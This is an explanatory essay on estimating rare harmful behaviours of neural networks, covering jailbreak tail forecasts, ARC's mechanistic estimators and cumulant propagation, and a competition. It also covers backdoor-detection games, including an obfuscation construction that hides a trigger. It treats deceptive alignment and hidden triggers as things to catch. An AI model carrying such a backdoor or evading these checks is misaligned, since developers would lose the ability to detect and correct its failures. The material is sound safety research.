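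They then use extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. Let Q(n) be the elicitation probability that one query in n exceeds. They assume that, for large n, −log Q(n) shrinks by the same factor each time n grows tenfold. Suppose one query in 100 has an elicitation probability above 10^-8 and one in 1,000 has one above 10^-4. The exponent halves, so they would forecast 10^-2 for one query in 10,000 and 10^-1 for one in 100,000. In practice, they fit the trend to the ten highest probabilities in the test set.

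In one set of experiments, a language model wrote 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, all meant to elicit instructions for making it. Jones and colleagues used 100 to 1,000 of these as test queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. It was too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a log-normal distribution to all the test queries. Jones and colleagues also forecast what fraction of queries would exceed a high threshold that almost none of the test queries had reached. These forecasts were off by a factor of about six or seven on average, compared with at least 2,000 for the simpler method.

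The approach assumes that future queries come from the same distribution as the test queries, so it doesn't cover attackers who adapt to the model. No one has shown that the trend continues beyond the range tested, which was at most three orders of magnitude. The trend may depend on the collection of queries as much as on the model. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, studied a similar pattern in repeated attempts at a set of tasks. The chance of failing every attempt at a given task falls exponentially with the number of attempts, but the average of this chance over all tasks falls only as a power law, because success probabilities differ so much from task to task. A different mix of tasks could therefore give a different curve for the same model.

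Forecasts of this kind estimate how risk grows with the number of queries. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) instead estimates the probability of a severe response to prompts drawn from one explicitly defined distribution. Its method, RARETRAP, needs only the model's responses, so it also works on commercial models that outsiders can access only through an interface. In tests on ten open-weight models, its estimates agreed closely with those from ordinary sampling wherever both were available. The paper does not claim that the method is accurate for probabilities much smaller than the ones compared in these tests.

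### What the methods assume

The methods estimate different quantities, so their results are not directly comparable. They also require different kinds of access to the model and rely on different assumptions about unobserved failures.

| Method | What it needs | What it assumes | Range of the tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| ITGIS and MHIS (Wu and Hilton) | gradients and the exact probability of each input | the search reaches most of the inputs that matter | down to 10^-9 |
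| QLD (Wu and Hilton) | activations before the last step | two uncorrelated parts of the activations are independent | down to 10^-9 |
| GA-AMLS (Parulekar and Liu) | activations before the last step | the fitted distribution is right in the tail | down to 10^-9 |
| Steered importance sampling (Angell and colleagues) | activations and output probabilities | the unsafe version gives the harmful answers that the original would give | down to about 10^-4 |
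| Logit extrapolation (Pernice and Aranguri) | logits of the model and of a less safe version | the straight line continues to the original model | down to about 10^-5 |
| Tail forecasts (Jones and colleagues) | an elicitation probability for each test query | the trend continues and future queries resemble the test queries | up to three orders of magnitude more queries |

A model whose behavior changes only when a particular trigger appears could violate all of these assumptions. Gradients may not lead towards the trigger, and activations sampled without it may not reveal how the model behaves with it. An unsafe version could misbehave for reasons unrelated to the trigger, and the most worrying test queries might also be unrelated to it. This problem affects QLD and GA-AMLS as much as the methods that use only outputs, because both also use ordinary cases to estimate the tail.

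The reduction in testing is also small compared with what a safety assurance requires. Even if a method still needed thirty times fewer tests at very low rates, it would take about 100 million tests, instead of three billion, to support a safety claim about a billion uses. An estimator that worked from the weights could in principle avoid these tests. For wide networks with random weights, ARC has since estimated some small probabilities more accurately than sampling does.

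## Mechanistic estimates that compete with sampling

ARC computed those probabilities from the weights alone, without running the networks on any input. ARC calls an estimate mechanistic if it is derived from the structure of the network, without assuming that unseen inputs behave like the ones already seen.

### What "mechanistic" means

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) illustrates this with a network that takes n bits as input. A rough calculation from the network's structure suggests that its average output is 0, but the network outputs 1 on each of the 100 inputs tested, out of 2^n possible inputs. Sampling would estimate the average as 1. A mechanistic estimator returns 100/2^n, which is almost 0 if n is large, because it changes its estimate only for the inputs it has checked, as in the earlier example of the sum with 2^256 terms. ARC believes that if the network always outputs 1,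 there is a short explanation of why, but the estimator is allowed to return 1 only if it is given that explanation. Without the explanation, the estimator is far less accurate than sampling.

In other cases the mechanistic estimate is better. The Liouville function of a whole number is 1 if the number has an even number of prime factors, counting repeats, and −1 otherwise. It is 1 for 6 = 2 × 3 and −1 for 8 = 2 × 2 × 2. The signs look like coin flips, so the presumption of independence estimates the sum over any long stretch of numbers as 0. The first thousand values sum to −14, and the first million sum to −530. Someone who treats the first thousand values as representative will estimate −14,000 for the million. A mechanistic estimate adds 0 for the remaining values and gives −14, which is much closer.

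ARC has no formal definition of "mechanistic". Its rule of thumb is that a mechanistic method avoids random and pseudorandom sampling, though it acknowledges that this is not entirely correct. For example, averaging over a fixed list of inputs uses no random numbers but is still a form of sampling.

### The matching sampling principle

ARC's conjecture concerns a network M with weights θ. It says that for every type of network there is an estimator G, and for every choice of weights an explanation π no longer than a fixed multiple of the list of weights, such that G meets three conditions for every error tolerance ε:

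1. G takes no longer than a fixed multiple of the time needed to run the network 1/ε² times.
2. The squared error of G's estimate is at most ε² times the variance of the network's output. This is the average squared error of an estimate from 1/ε² random samples.
3. G is mechanistic.

For example, if ε = 0.01, G can take as long as about 10,000 runs, and its error must be at most about 1% of the output's standard deviation.

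Random sampling meets the first two conditions on average without needing an explanation of the network, so only the third condition makes the conjecture substantive, and nobody has defined it. Without a definition, nobody can prove or refute the conjecture, and two people could accept the same theorem about an estimator yet disagree about whether it confirms the conjecture. ARC replies that its researchers have strong enough opinions about what counts as mechanistic for the conjecture to guide their work.

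ARC believes the principle because deliberately choosing what to check should never be worse than checking at random. For example, a simple calculation might suggest that a circuit with 100 input bits and an output of 0 or 1 has an average output of 0.5, when the true average is 0.49. About 10,000 samples would reveal the difference. With so many possible inputs, the difference is too large to be an accident, so some structure must account for it. Perhaps different parts of the circuit are correlated because they use the same input bits. In that case, π can describe the correlation, and G can correct its estimate without running the circuit.

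Or perhaps only the first ten bits affect the output, and the circuit outputs 1 for 49% of their 1,024 combinations, for no particular reason. If π includes the fact that only these bits matter, G can still get the exact answer by running the circuit once for each combination. If it can run only 512 combinations, it uses 0.5 as the average for the others. Its typical error is then about 1.1 percentage points, compared with 2.2 for 512 random samples. Because the advantage can be this small, ARC conjectures only that mechanistic estimates can match sampling in general.

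This version of the principle has a loophole: π could contain the network's average output, and G could copy it. ARC closes the loophole by giving the network a second input c, called the context. G now has to estimate the average output over x for a randomly chosen c, and the second condition applies to the average error over all contexts. A 100-bit context gives 2^100 averages, far too many for π to list. π therefore has to contain something that helps G estimate most of them, and ARC expects that to be a description of the network's structure.

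The principle does not require G to check that π is true. Suppose a network behaves like a random function but, by chance, its average output is far from what one would expect. ARC allows π to include this claim without justification. Verifying it might multiply G's computation by the number of weights in the network, which ARC does not expect to be feasible. A developer who relies on an estimate would therefore have to trust the process that produced the explanation. A separate "train and explain" version of the principle covers how to find the explanation.

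### Half-spaces and other random products

The problems ARC has solved so far contain only random objects, which play the role of the context, so the explanation π is empty. These results show that mechanistic estimates can compete with sampling when there is no learned structure to explain, but they don't test whether an explanation of a trained network would help.

The first problem is to find the fraction of all directions that lie within 90° of every one of k random vectors in n dimensions. The directions within 90° of a single vector make up its half-space, which contains half of all directions, so the presumption of independence gives 2^−k. But the true fraction depends on the angles between the vectors. Two half-spaces share a third of all directions if their vectors are 60° apart, and a sixth if they are 120° apart. There is no simple formula for the fraction when there are many vectors.

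Let h_t(x) be 1 if the direction x lies in the half-space of the t-th vector, and 0 otherwise. The answer is the average of the product h₁(x) × h₂(x) × ... × h_k(x) over all directions. ARC's algorithm approximates this product one vector at a time. It starts with the constant 1, multiplies it by h₁, and replaces the result with the low-degree polynomial that fits it best over all directions. It then multiplies this polynomial by h₂, finds the best polynomial again, and continues through h_k. The estimate is the average of the final polynomial, which can be computed exactly.

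The polynomial's degree d is the largest whole number for which n^d is at most 1/ε². In 100 dimensions, with the computing time of a million samples, the degree is 3. The hard part was finding each polynomial quickly enough. ARC did this using Hermite polynomials, which are also central to its method for neural networks.

ARC reports that the algorithm competes with sampling in theory and in practice. ARC has extended the approach to two other problems. One is to estimate how many settings of a list of bits satisfy a random k-CNF, a set of conditions that each require at least one of k randomly chosen bits to have a particular value. Each factor in the product is 1 if a condition holds and 0 if it doesn't. The other is to estimate the permanent of a matrix whose entries are randomly 1 or −1. The permanent is also an average of products. To form each product, one chooses a random sign for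 each column, adds up each row with those signs, and multiplies all the row sums and all the signs together.

ARC now describes these as "relatively general methods" for problems involving averages of random products. But they depend on symmetry, as in the half-space problem, where each vector is equally likely to point in any direction. ARC has no general solution for vectors that favour some directions over others, or for vectors that a learning algorithm has chosen.

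### One unit and then a layer

In a neural network, the results of one layer become the inputs of the next, so an error in one layer affects all later ones. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) studies the simplest networks of this kind, multilayer perceptrons (MLPs). (The first author is Wilson Wu. Gabriel Wu wrote the earlier papers on the max-of-k model and on rare outputs.) Each layer of an MLP only multiplies its inputs by weights and applies a non-linear rule, without attention. The width n is the number of units in each layer. The weights and inputs are independent normal random numbers, as weights often are before training. The task is to estimate the average output of one particular network over all inputs.

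Consider a single ReLU unit whose input z is a standard normal variable. Half the time z is negative and the output is 0. Otherwise the output is z. Its average is 1/√(2π), or about 0.399, and the average of its square is 1/2, so its variance is 1/2 − 1/(2π), or about 0.341. More generally, if the input is normal with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the average output is

μ Φ(μ/σ) + σ φ(μ/σ),

where φ is the height of the standard bell curve at a given point and Φ is the area under it to the left of that point. For μ = 0.5 and σ = 1, the average is about 0.698.

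A unit in the next layer receives a weighted sum of the outputs of all the units before it. In a network of width 256, this sum has 256 terms, so its distribution is close to normal even though the individual terms are far from normal. We can compute its mean and variance from the weights, apply the formula above, and repeat this through the last layer. The result depends on the network's actual weights, whereas most theory of wide random networks averages over all possible weights. Here that average is 0, because positive and negative weights are equally likely. Wu and colleagues note that formulas for passing means and variances through a network go back at least to 1999.

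### Adding the departures from normality

The weighted sums are only approximately normal. The output of a ReLU unit is lopsided, with many zeros and a long tail of positive values. Its skewness, the usual measure of this, is about 1.64. If we add up 256 independent outputs with equal weights, the skewness of the sum is 1.64/16, or about 0.10. Now suppose that this sum has mean 0.5 and standard deviation 1, and enters another ReLU unit. The skewness changes the average output by about

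−(0.10/6) × 0.5 × φ(0.5) ≈ −0.003,

from 0.698 to 0.695. It takes about 60,000 random samples to bring the sampling error down to 0.003. An estimate that ignores skewness can therefore beat a small number of samples, but not a large one.

Cumulants describe these departures systematically. The first cumulants of a set of variables are their means, and the second are their variances and covariances. The third cumulant of three variables is the average product of their deviations from their means. Cumulants from the third onwards are all 0 for a normal distribution, and they capture relations among three or more variables that covariances miss. In the earlier example of two fair bits x and y and a bit w that is 1 when exactly one of them is 1, covariance propagation estimated the average of xyw as 1/8. The third cumulant of x, y and w is −1/8, and adding it gives the correct answer, 0.

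Cumulant propagation tracks all cumulants up to some order K:

1. Begin with the cumulants of the inputs. Each input has variance 1, and all the other cumulants are 0.
2. To pass through a set of weights, apply the weights to every index of every cumulant. The mean of a weighted sum is the weighted sum of the means, its variance uses the weights twice, its third cumulant uses them three times, and so on. This step introduces no new error.
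3. To pass through the non-linear rule, approximate the rule with polynomials and calculate the cumulants of the result.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for each layer, and return the means of the outputs.

The approximation in step 3 uses Hermite polynomials, because keeping only the first few gives the smallest average squared error when the input is normal. For a standard normal input, the first terms are

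ReLU(z) ≈ 0.399 + 0.5 z + 0.199 (z² − 1).

A general formula then gives the cumulants of the outputs in terms of these coefficients and the cumulants of the inputs. The algorithm keeps only some of the formula's terms.

It matters which terms it drops. For two ReLU units whose inputs are standard normal with correlation ρ, the covariance of the outputs is

0.25 ρ + 0.0796 ρ² + 0.0066 ρ⁴ + ...

In a wide random network, the correlation between two different units is typically around 1/√n, or 1/16 at width 256. Keeping only the first two terms then causes an error of about 10⁻⁷. But the variance of a single unit corresponds to ρ = 1, where the first two terms give 0.330 instead of 0.341, however wide the network is.

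Wu and colleagues therefore treat cumulants with repeated units separately, by expanding powers of the non-linear rule. For K = 2, this gives exact variances for normal inputs. For odd K, they also track one extra number that summarises the cumulants of the next order. When they removed both adjustments, the error no longer fell as the network became wider, and the method could not compete with sampling.

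The number of cumulants grows quickly with their order. At width 256, the table of third cumulants has about 17 million entries and the table of fourth cumulants has 4.3 billion. Wu and colleagues found a way to store these tables as products of smaller ones, which reduces the computation by a factor of about n without changing the estimate.

### Results for wide random networks

Running a network of width n once takes about n² multiplications per layer, so sampling with a squared error of ε² takes time of order n²/ε². Wu and colleagues prove that the factorised version of their method takes time of order n/ε² when ε² is no larger than about 1/n². For any fixed number of layers, their method is therefore faster than sampling once the network is wide enough.

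The theorem covers only polynomial activation functions, which excludes ReLU, though Wu and colleagues believe they could extend it. It also bounds only the average error over random networks, so the error for an individual network could exceed the bound. This would be a serious gap in a safety assurance for an individual model, because a trained network's weights are not chosen at random.

The theorem doesn't specify what width is enough, so Wu and colleagues tested ReLU networks with widths from 4 to 256 and with 2 to 12 hidden layers (the layers between the input and the output). They got the true averages from about 17 billion samples per network. At width 256 with 2 hidden layers, the best versions of their method beat sampling by a factor of about 1,000. With 4 hidden layers, the factor was mostly between 10 and 100. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* reports that in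 some cases the method reached the same squared error as sampling with less than 1/100 of the operations. With 8 hidden layers, the method did worse than sampling when K was 4.

Wu and colleagues conjecture that the squared error, as a fraction of the output's variance, is at most a constant times (L/n)^K, where L is the number of hidden layers and n is the width. At K = 4, doubling the depth makes this bound 16 times larger, and doubling the width as well cancels the increase. Larger models need not have a larger ratio of depth to width. The ratio is 1/64 for 4 layers of width 256, and 1/128 for GPT-3, which had 96 layers and a width of 12,288. However, the conjecture does not cover GPT-3's attention layers or trained weights.

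The comparison counts arithmetic operations, not running time, and ARC says the method is often slower than sampling on a real machine. The tables of cumulants are symmetric, so the current program computes many entries more than once, and Wu and colleagues leave these unnecessary operations out of the count. Some operations that make up a small part of the count also take most of the running time. ARC says it made no serious attempt to speed up the method.

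### Rare outputs

Wu and colleagues also tested the method on rare events by replacing the last ReLU with a function that returns 1 if its input is greater than 3 and 0 otherwise. The average output is then the probability that this input exceeds 3. They used networks of width 256 with 4 hidden layers and tracked cumulants up to the third. The method used about as much computation as 5,695 random samples.

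With that many samples, sampling is worse than always guessing 0 once the probability falls below 1/N, or about 1 in 5,700. The mechanistic estimate still had a relative error under 30% at probabilities 100 times lower, around 2 in a million. Sampling would need about six million runs to be that accurate, more than a thousand times N. The mechanistic method beat sampling and three other methods down to probabilities nearly 10,000 times lower than 1/N.

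Small departures from normality matter much more for rare events than for averages. Suppose the threshold is 4.6 standard deviations above the mean. If the input is normal, the probability of exceeding the threshold is about 2.1 in a million. Adding a skewness of 0.10 raises this to about 5.5 in a million, if we ignore higher cumulants. The same skewness changed the average output of a ReLU unit by less than half a percent. Further out in the tail, higher cumulants also become important, which probably explains why a method that stops at the third cumulant eventually fails.

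These results support the premise that an estimator can predict events that tests would miss. However, the event here is mild, because a unit's input in a wide random network is nearly normal and the tail of its distribution continues the pattern of its common values. A trained model with a hidden trigger could have a second way of producing the output that barely affects the first few cumulants.

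### Training on an estimate

Cumulant propagation gives a formula for the average error in terms of the weights, so a program can train a network by reducing the formula's value instead of the error on examples. ARC calls this mechanistic training.

Mechanistic training, like training on activation-based estimates, could make a disastrous output less likely even if that output never occurred during training. ARC hopes this will catch deceptive alignment during training, even when the model behaves well on every training input. ARC expects models trained this way to differ from ordinary ones, because they would use some of their capacity to avoid rare disasters and might perform worse elsewhere as a result.

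The only demonstration so far in ARC's paper is very small. Wu and colleagues trained a student network of width 8 to imitate a random teacher network of width 16, both with 4 hidden layers. They call this mechanistic distillation. The method worked, but was slightly less efficient than ordinary training with about the same number of operations per step.

Wu and colleagues suggest that the estimates may have become less accurate as training made the student's weights less random. The student's depth was also half its width, whereas the method works best on networks that are much wider than they are deep. They did not test whether this kind of training makes a rare event less likely, which is its intended purpose. An earlier method went slightly further with trained networks. Wu and colleagues report that in 2022 Fischer and colleagues used only means and covariances to train small models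 on tasks such as recognising handwritten digits.

### The White-Box Estimation Challenge

In 2026, ARC and the competition platform AIcrowd invited the public to improve on these results. Contestants write a program that receives the weights of a random ReLU network and estimates the average activation of each unit in the last layer. The program has a fixed budget of arithmetic operations, and AIcrowd scores it by its squared error, with a bonus for using less than the budget. Prizes total more than $150,000. Contestants may use any method, including sampling, but ARC wrote that it strongly expected the best possible algorithms to be mechanistic. It also acknowledged that its own methods break down as networks get deeper.

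AIcrowd's *Phase 1 of the White-Box Estimation Challenge is LIVE* (2026) set the width at 256 and the depth at 32 layers, a depth-to-width ratio of 1/8. The compute budget was enough to run each network about 65,000 times. Sampling did better than ARC had expected. According to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* (2026), the best methods in Phase 1 tended to be variations of sampling.

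*A technique census of Phase 1*, a survey of the published entries by the contestant jamesrahenry, explains why cumulant propagation did badly. Each layer adds a small error to the estimated means, and later layers pass it on almost unchanged, so the errors build up over 32 layers. One contestant found that tracking third cumulants improved the estimate by a factor of 46 at depth 4 but only 1.3 at depth 32. Tracking fourth cumulants took more memory than the machine had.

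Another contestant multiplied the estimates from covariance propagation by 0.9921. This cut their squared error to about a third, which matched the accuracy of tracking third cumulants with 1/500 of the compute. Nobody has derived this number mathematically. A fitted constant can thus match the accuracy of a more detailed model of the network without explaining how the network behaves.

The best published entries used some knowledge of the network to sample more efficiently. In a ReLU network without added constants, doubling the input doubles the output, so a program can account for the input's length exactly and sample only its direction. Two teams independently used the same 66,048 directions, chosen so that the average over them is exact for every polynomial up to degree 5. Another team used a rough calculation to find units that are nearly always on or nearly always off, then used most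 of its samples on the rest.

These entries are hard to classify under ARC's distinction. The fixed set of directions involves no randomness and is provably accurate for polynomials, but its accuracy on the rest of the network's behavior still depends on the chosen directions being representative. The published entries may also not represent the competition well, because the most accurate ones on the leaderboard came with no description of their methods.

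For Phase 2, the organisers made the networks wider and shallower so that methods like cumulant propagation would be more competitive. The networks have 16 layers of width 1,024, which gives the same depth-to-width ratio (1/64) as the 4-layer networks in ARC's paper. The budget again allows about 65,000 runs. If a mechanistic method won this phase, it would show that such methods work well on networks of a favourable shape, but it would not overturn the Phase 1 result for deeper networks.

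At this ratio, cumulant propagation works much better than sampling. 504aldo's *Everything we tried* describes an entry that was about tenth on the public leaderboard in September 2026. It tracks third cumulants and approximates the fourth, and 504aldo reports a score about 200 times better than sampling. Its squared error was 2.1 × 10^-8, compared with 3.9 × 10^-6 for covariance propagation. ARC's third-order algorithm would have needed 3.7 times the allowed number of operations, so much of the work went into reducing that number. About 95% of the remaining computation is for third cumulants. Every layer produces new ones that still matter at the end of the network, and leaving out even one layer's contribution roughly quadrupled the error.

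The approximation for the fourth cumulants halved the error with almost no extra computation. It assumes that part of the fourth-order information is proportional to the covariances, with one constant per layer. 504aldo fitted these constants on eight public networks and does not know why the approximation works. Claude, a language model, wrote all the code under 504aldo's direction. ARC's *Algorithmic contribution prize guidelines* state that ARC is less interested in fitted constants and opaque code written by language models, and a separate prize goes to the entry that most improves ARC's understanding of the problem.

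Phase 2 closes on 17 October 2026. By early October, AIcrowd had not published final results for either phase and was still re-running the Phase 1 entries on new networks. The final ranking could differ from the public leaderboard because contestants may have tuned their programs to the networks they could see.

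## From random to trained networks

Cumulant propagation works on random networks because their weights have no pattern. Training introduces patterns, and developers need assurance about trained networks. The second premise of ARC's argument is that someone can find an explanation of a trained network using an amount of compute comparable to that used to train it.

### Why methods for random weights fail after training

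Cumulant propagation can leave out relations among many units when the weights are random, because the effects of those relations mostly cancel. Suppose that any three of the 256 units in a layer have the same small third cumulant c, and that a unit in the next layer adds up their outputs with weights of 1/16 or −1/16. The third cumulant of the sum is about c times the cube of the sum of the weights. If the signs are random, the weights typically add up to about 1 or −1, and the third cumulant stays about as small as c. If training makes all the weights positive, they add up to 16, and the third cumulant is about 4,096 times c. The corresponding factor is 256 for covariances and 65,536 for fourth cumulants, so a high-order term that was safe to leave out before training can become one of the largest.

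An estimator can't track every term, since a layer of 256 units has about a trillion fifth cumulants. ARC suspects that only specific high-order terms matter in a trained network, and that the explanation π could identify them. ARC compares its plan to a proof by induction, which establishes a first case and then shows that each case leads to the next. The base case is a network with random weights, where every training run starts. The inductive step would be a rule for updating π after each small change to the weights. ARC regards its results on random networks as part of the base case and expects the inductive step to be much harder.

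One idea is for π to describe a structured distribution from which the trained weights could be a random draw. For example, if training gives a group of weights a positive average, π would include that average and the estimator would treat the remaining variation as random. ARC doesn't think this works as it stands. A network might begin by applying a one-way function (one that is easy to compute but infeasible to reverse) to its weights. Its behaviour would then depend on the function's output, and a description of the original weights could miss the pattern that matters.

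Michael Winer, who wrote the Alignment Research Center's 2026 overview, gives the example of AlphaZero, a game-playing network that learned without any training data. The rules of the games, the training algorithm and a random seed determine all its weights, so a very short program describes it completely. But this program must repeat the whole training run before it produces anything, which makes it useless to an estimator. Winer suggests that π could be a series of programs, each longer but faster to run than the last. He describes much of this part of the agenda as half-baked.

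### Train and explain

The matching sampling principle is only the claim that a good explanation exists. The Alignment Research Center has a second version, "train and explain", in which an algorithm must also find that explanation. A training algorithm T takes a random seed s, which fixes random choices such as the starting weights and the order of the examples, and returns the weights T(s). An explaining algorithm E takes the same seed and returns the explanation E(s). The conjecture is that for every T there is an E that runs for at most a fixed multiple of T's running time, and whose explanations let a mechanistic estimator match random sampling on average over the seeds.

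Since E has the seed, it can follow the whole training run, which can reveal things that the finished weights do not. Suppose T tries many random networks and keeps the one whose average output is furthest from what its structure suggests. The finished weights contain no short explanation for the unusual average, but E can detect the selection and record it in π.

Even if the conjecture is true and a suitable E exists for each training algorithm, a developer would still have to work out how to write it. The conjecture also bounds only the average error over many training runs, and she usually has just one. At a given tolerance, the estimator could be badly wrong about a small fraction of models.

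ARC's older post *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?* gives a reason to expect the search for an explanation to be computationally feasible. Suppose an explanation needs no more parameters than the network. If training were a random search for good weights, a random search for the explanation would take no longer than training. Real training improves the weights in small steps, so the explanation would need to change by no more than the network does at each step.

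The post gives an example where the explanation is longer than the thing it explains. The Game of Life is a grid of cells that turn on and off according to fixed rules, which take about 200 bits to write down. A correlation between cells may have no explanation except the behaviour of a particular pattern of 250 cells. ARC answers that a pattern can cause a large correlation only if it often arises by chance, so a search that uses as much compute as running the simulation should find it. ARC therefore conjectured that finding an explanation takes no more compute than finding and running the model. At the time it had neither a strong argument for this nor a clear counterexample. The answer works less well for rare failures, because a search of that size would probably miss a pattern that hardly ever arises.

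In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano (2026) thinks it very likely that all computational phenomena have good explanations, but he puts the chance that explaining a trained network is not much harder than training it below 50%. His main reason for hope is that mathematicians have discovered thousands of phenomena by hand and reliably explained them by hand too. Gradient descent, the step-by-step method that trains networks, might likewise find both the behaviour and its explanation. The comparison may be too favourable, because mathematicians tend to choose problems they have some chance of solving.

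Christiano gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers' work obsolete. David Matolcsi, the former ARC researcher, puts the chance at about zero, though he recalls that his colleagues usually said 10 to 20%.

### A trained layer on top of a random one

The first trained network that ARC seriously tried to explain has a single, very wide hidden layer and one output. The first-layer weights are random, and training adjusts only the second-layer weights. The task is to estimate the network's average output over normally distributed inputs, using an explanation that an algorithm produces from the full record of training.

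The Alignment Research Center doesn't expect cumulant propagation to work here, because the second-layer weights could make high-order cumulants the largest. It instead works with f, the weighted sum entering the output unit, as a function of the inputs. The cumulants of f determine the average output. A polynomial in the inputs can approximate f, and its coefficients give the cumulants. For a single standard normal input z and f = az + b(z² − 1), the variance is a² + 2b² and the third cumulant is 6a²b + 8b³. With many inputs, each coefficient becomes a table of numbers, and each product in these formulas becomes a sum over the entries of several tables. Because f needs a polynomial of high degree, the full formula has infinitely many terms.

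π can store the tables. A network with a million hidden units has a million second-layer weights, so π can hold about a million numbers, which is the size of the degree-3 table for 100 inputs. ARC believes an explainer can learn the tables while the network trains. Adding up the terms is harder. Brute force works only if the hidden layer is enormous compared with the input. Otherwise, ARC needs faster ways to compute the terms and a way to recognise which are too small to matter. In 2025 it had only a partial solution.

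ARC has not announced a complete solution on its blog since then. Even a complete one would cover only a narrow kind of network, and ARC was unsure whether the algorithm would be faster than sampling in practice.

### Networks with fewer than 1,500 parameters

ARC's *AlgZoo* is a collection of networks with 8 to 1,408 parameters, trained to carry out simple algorithmic tasks. ARC has worked longest on the ones that find the position of the second-largest number in a list. These networks read the list one number at a time and keep a few values, called the hidden state, between steps. At each step, the network multiplies the hidden state by one set of weights, adds the new number times another set, and applies ReLU. After the last number, a final set of weights turns the hidden state into a score for each position.

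| Parameters | Numbers in the list | Accuracy | What ARC explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | about 99.99% | the whole network, with an almost exact estimate |
| 32 | 3 | 98.5% | "more-or-less" the whole network, with an estimate about as efficient as sampling |
| 432 | 10 | 95.3% | some of the hidden units, with no estimate that competes with sampling |

For a list of two numbers, x₀ and x₁, the second-largest is the smaller one. A network with all its weights equal to 1 or −1 can always identify it. One hidden value ends up as x₁ − x₀ if that is positive and 0 otherwise, and the other does the same for x₀ − x₁. The trained network is slightly less exact. The difference between its two scores is a₀x₀ − a₁x₁, where a₀ and a₁ are positive and take different values in six regions of the plane. In four regions, knowing which number is larger is enough to prove that the network always answers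 correctly. In the other two, a₀ and a₁ agree to about one part in 2,000, so the network is wrong only when x₀ and x₁ are almost equal. This gives an error rate of about 1 in 13,000, very close to the measured rate. Sampling would take tens of thousands of runs to get as close.

The total surprise of this explanation is about 40 bits. The signs and sizes of the weights account for 14 bits, the comparisons in the four regions for 4, and the two near-equalities for 22. ARC considers it plausible that training applied about 40 bits of selection. If so, the explanation would meet ARC's standard for full understanding.

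The number of regions grows exponentially with the number of steps, so checking them one by one is impractical for longer lists. For the 32-parameter network, ARC used approximate symmetries to reduce the number of checks. For the 432-parameter network, it identified the roles of five of the 16 hidden units. Two together track the largest number so far. The other three compare the latest number with that maximum, or with what it would be if one earlier number were left out. ARC used this idea to build by hand a network with 22 hidden units that is 99% accurate. But ARC could not interpret the dense connections of most of the other 11 units in the trained network, and it did not account for the errors in its approximations.

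ARC would regard an estimate that matched sampling on this network as a major breakthrough. A commenter under *Returning to ARC* claims to have calculated the network's accuracy from its weights, but the code is private. The commenter's summary, written by a language model, reports agreement with a sampled value to six decimal places. Sampling reaches that precision only after tens of billions of runs, so the claim needs independent checking.

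All of this work, like Wu's estimator for the transformer that finds the largest of ten numbers, relied on people analysing a finished network by hand. These results support the claim that small trained networks have explanations, but they are little evidence for the second premise, which requires an algorithm to build the explanation during training. ARC has not yet demonstrated such an algorithm on any trained network.

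### Weights that hide their structure

It may even be impossible to find the explanation in the finished weights. Most cryptographers believe that indistinguishability obfuscation is possible. It scrambles a program without changing what it computes, so that if two programs of the same size compute the same function, nobody can efficiently tell which of them a scrambled version came from. Somebody could scramble a neural network this way too, and the Alignment Research Center accepts that standard analysis of its weights would then be hopeless in the worst case.

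This is compatible with the no-coincidence principle. The original program and the random choices used to scramble it would together explain the network's behaviour, but no efficient search could recover them. The first premise of ARC's argument could therefore be true while the second is false.

ARC answers that the explainer must track the model during training. Someone who scrambles a program starts with a readable version, which an observer could record before it is scrambled. Similarly, the explainer would add each fact to π as the model learns it. If the model then planned a catastrophe using a chemical fact that no human knows, the estimator would have that fact too. Some people describe this as training a second model that is known to be honest, which Winer calls "very loosely correct".

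Nobody has shown that ordinary training scrambles weights in the cryptographic sense, so the objection is only about what could happen. But if ARC's answer is needed, it limits who could get an assurance. Matolcsi notes that a company might adapt a model it trained years earlier without an explainer present. As he understood ARC's position, this could make the plan fail, and ARC might have to ask the company to train a new model from scratch. An outside auditor who received only the weights would have the same problem.

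### What ARC proved about backdoors

A backdoor is a change to a model that makes it behave differently on a secret trigger. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, study whether someone who has the finished model can detect the trigger when it arrives. They define a game:

1. The attacker chooses an input distribution D and a function f, from an agreed class, that answers 0 or 1.
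2. A random draw from D gives the trigger x*.
3. The attacker chooses a function f* from the same class that differs from f on x*, but on no more than a fraction ε of all inputs.
4. The defender receives either f with a random input or f* with x*, with equal probability, and has to say which.

The attacker must choose f before seeing the trigger. Otherwise she could choose an f that already had a backdoor at x* and an f* that removed it, and the defender might be unable to tell which function was the original.

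With unlimited computing power, the defender is almost certain to win if ε is much smaller than 1 divided by the class's VC dimension, which is the largest number of inputs on which functions in the class can produce every combination of answers. Suppose the VC dimension is 100 and f and f* differ on one input in a million. The defender draws 100,000 random inputs and uses the received function's answers on them to predict the answer for the suspicious input. If the sampled answers were all correct, this prediction would be wrong at most 0.1% of the time. The sample has up to a 10% chance of including an input on which f and f* differ, so she repeats the procedure with new samples and takes a majority vote. If the function's actual answer differs from the prediction, she concludes the input is a trigger.

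The results are different when the defender has to work in polynomial time. Christiano and colleagues prove that she can still defend any class of functions that an algorithm can learn efficiently, and some classes that no algorithm can learn efficiently. But under standard cryptographic assumptions, she can't defend the class of all polynomial-size circuits. The attacker takes a function whose answers look random and makes a version that works everywhere except at x*. The attacker then stores the opposite answer for x* and scrambles the program to hide the special case.

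For some classes, looking at the function's structure is enough. A decision tree checks one bit of the input at a time until it reaches an answer. In a tree with 1,000 endpoints, a random input has only about a 0.1% chance of needing 20 or more checks. Suppose the attacker may change the answer for at most one input in a trillion. If the trigger reached an endpoint after fewer than 20 checks in both the original tree and the changed one, the trees would differ on more than three inputs in a trillion. The changed tree must therefore almost always make at least 20 checks on the trigger, and the defender only has to count them. This is faster than learning the tree from examples.

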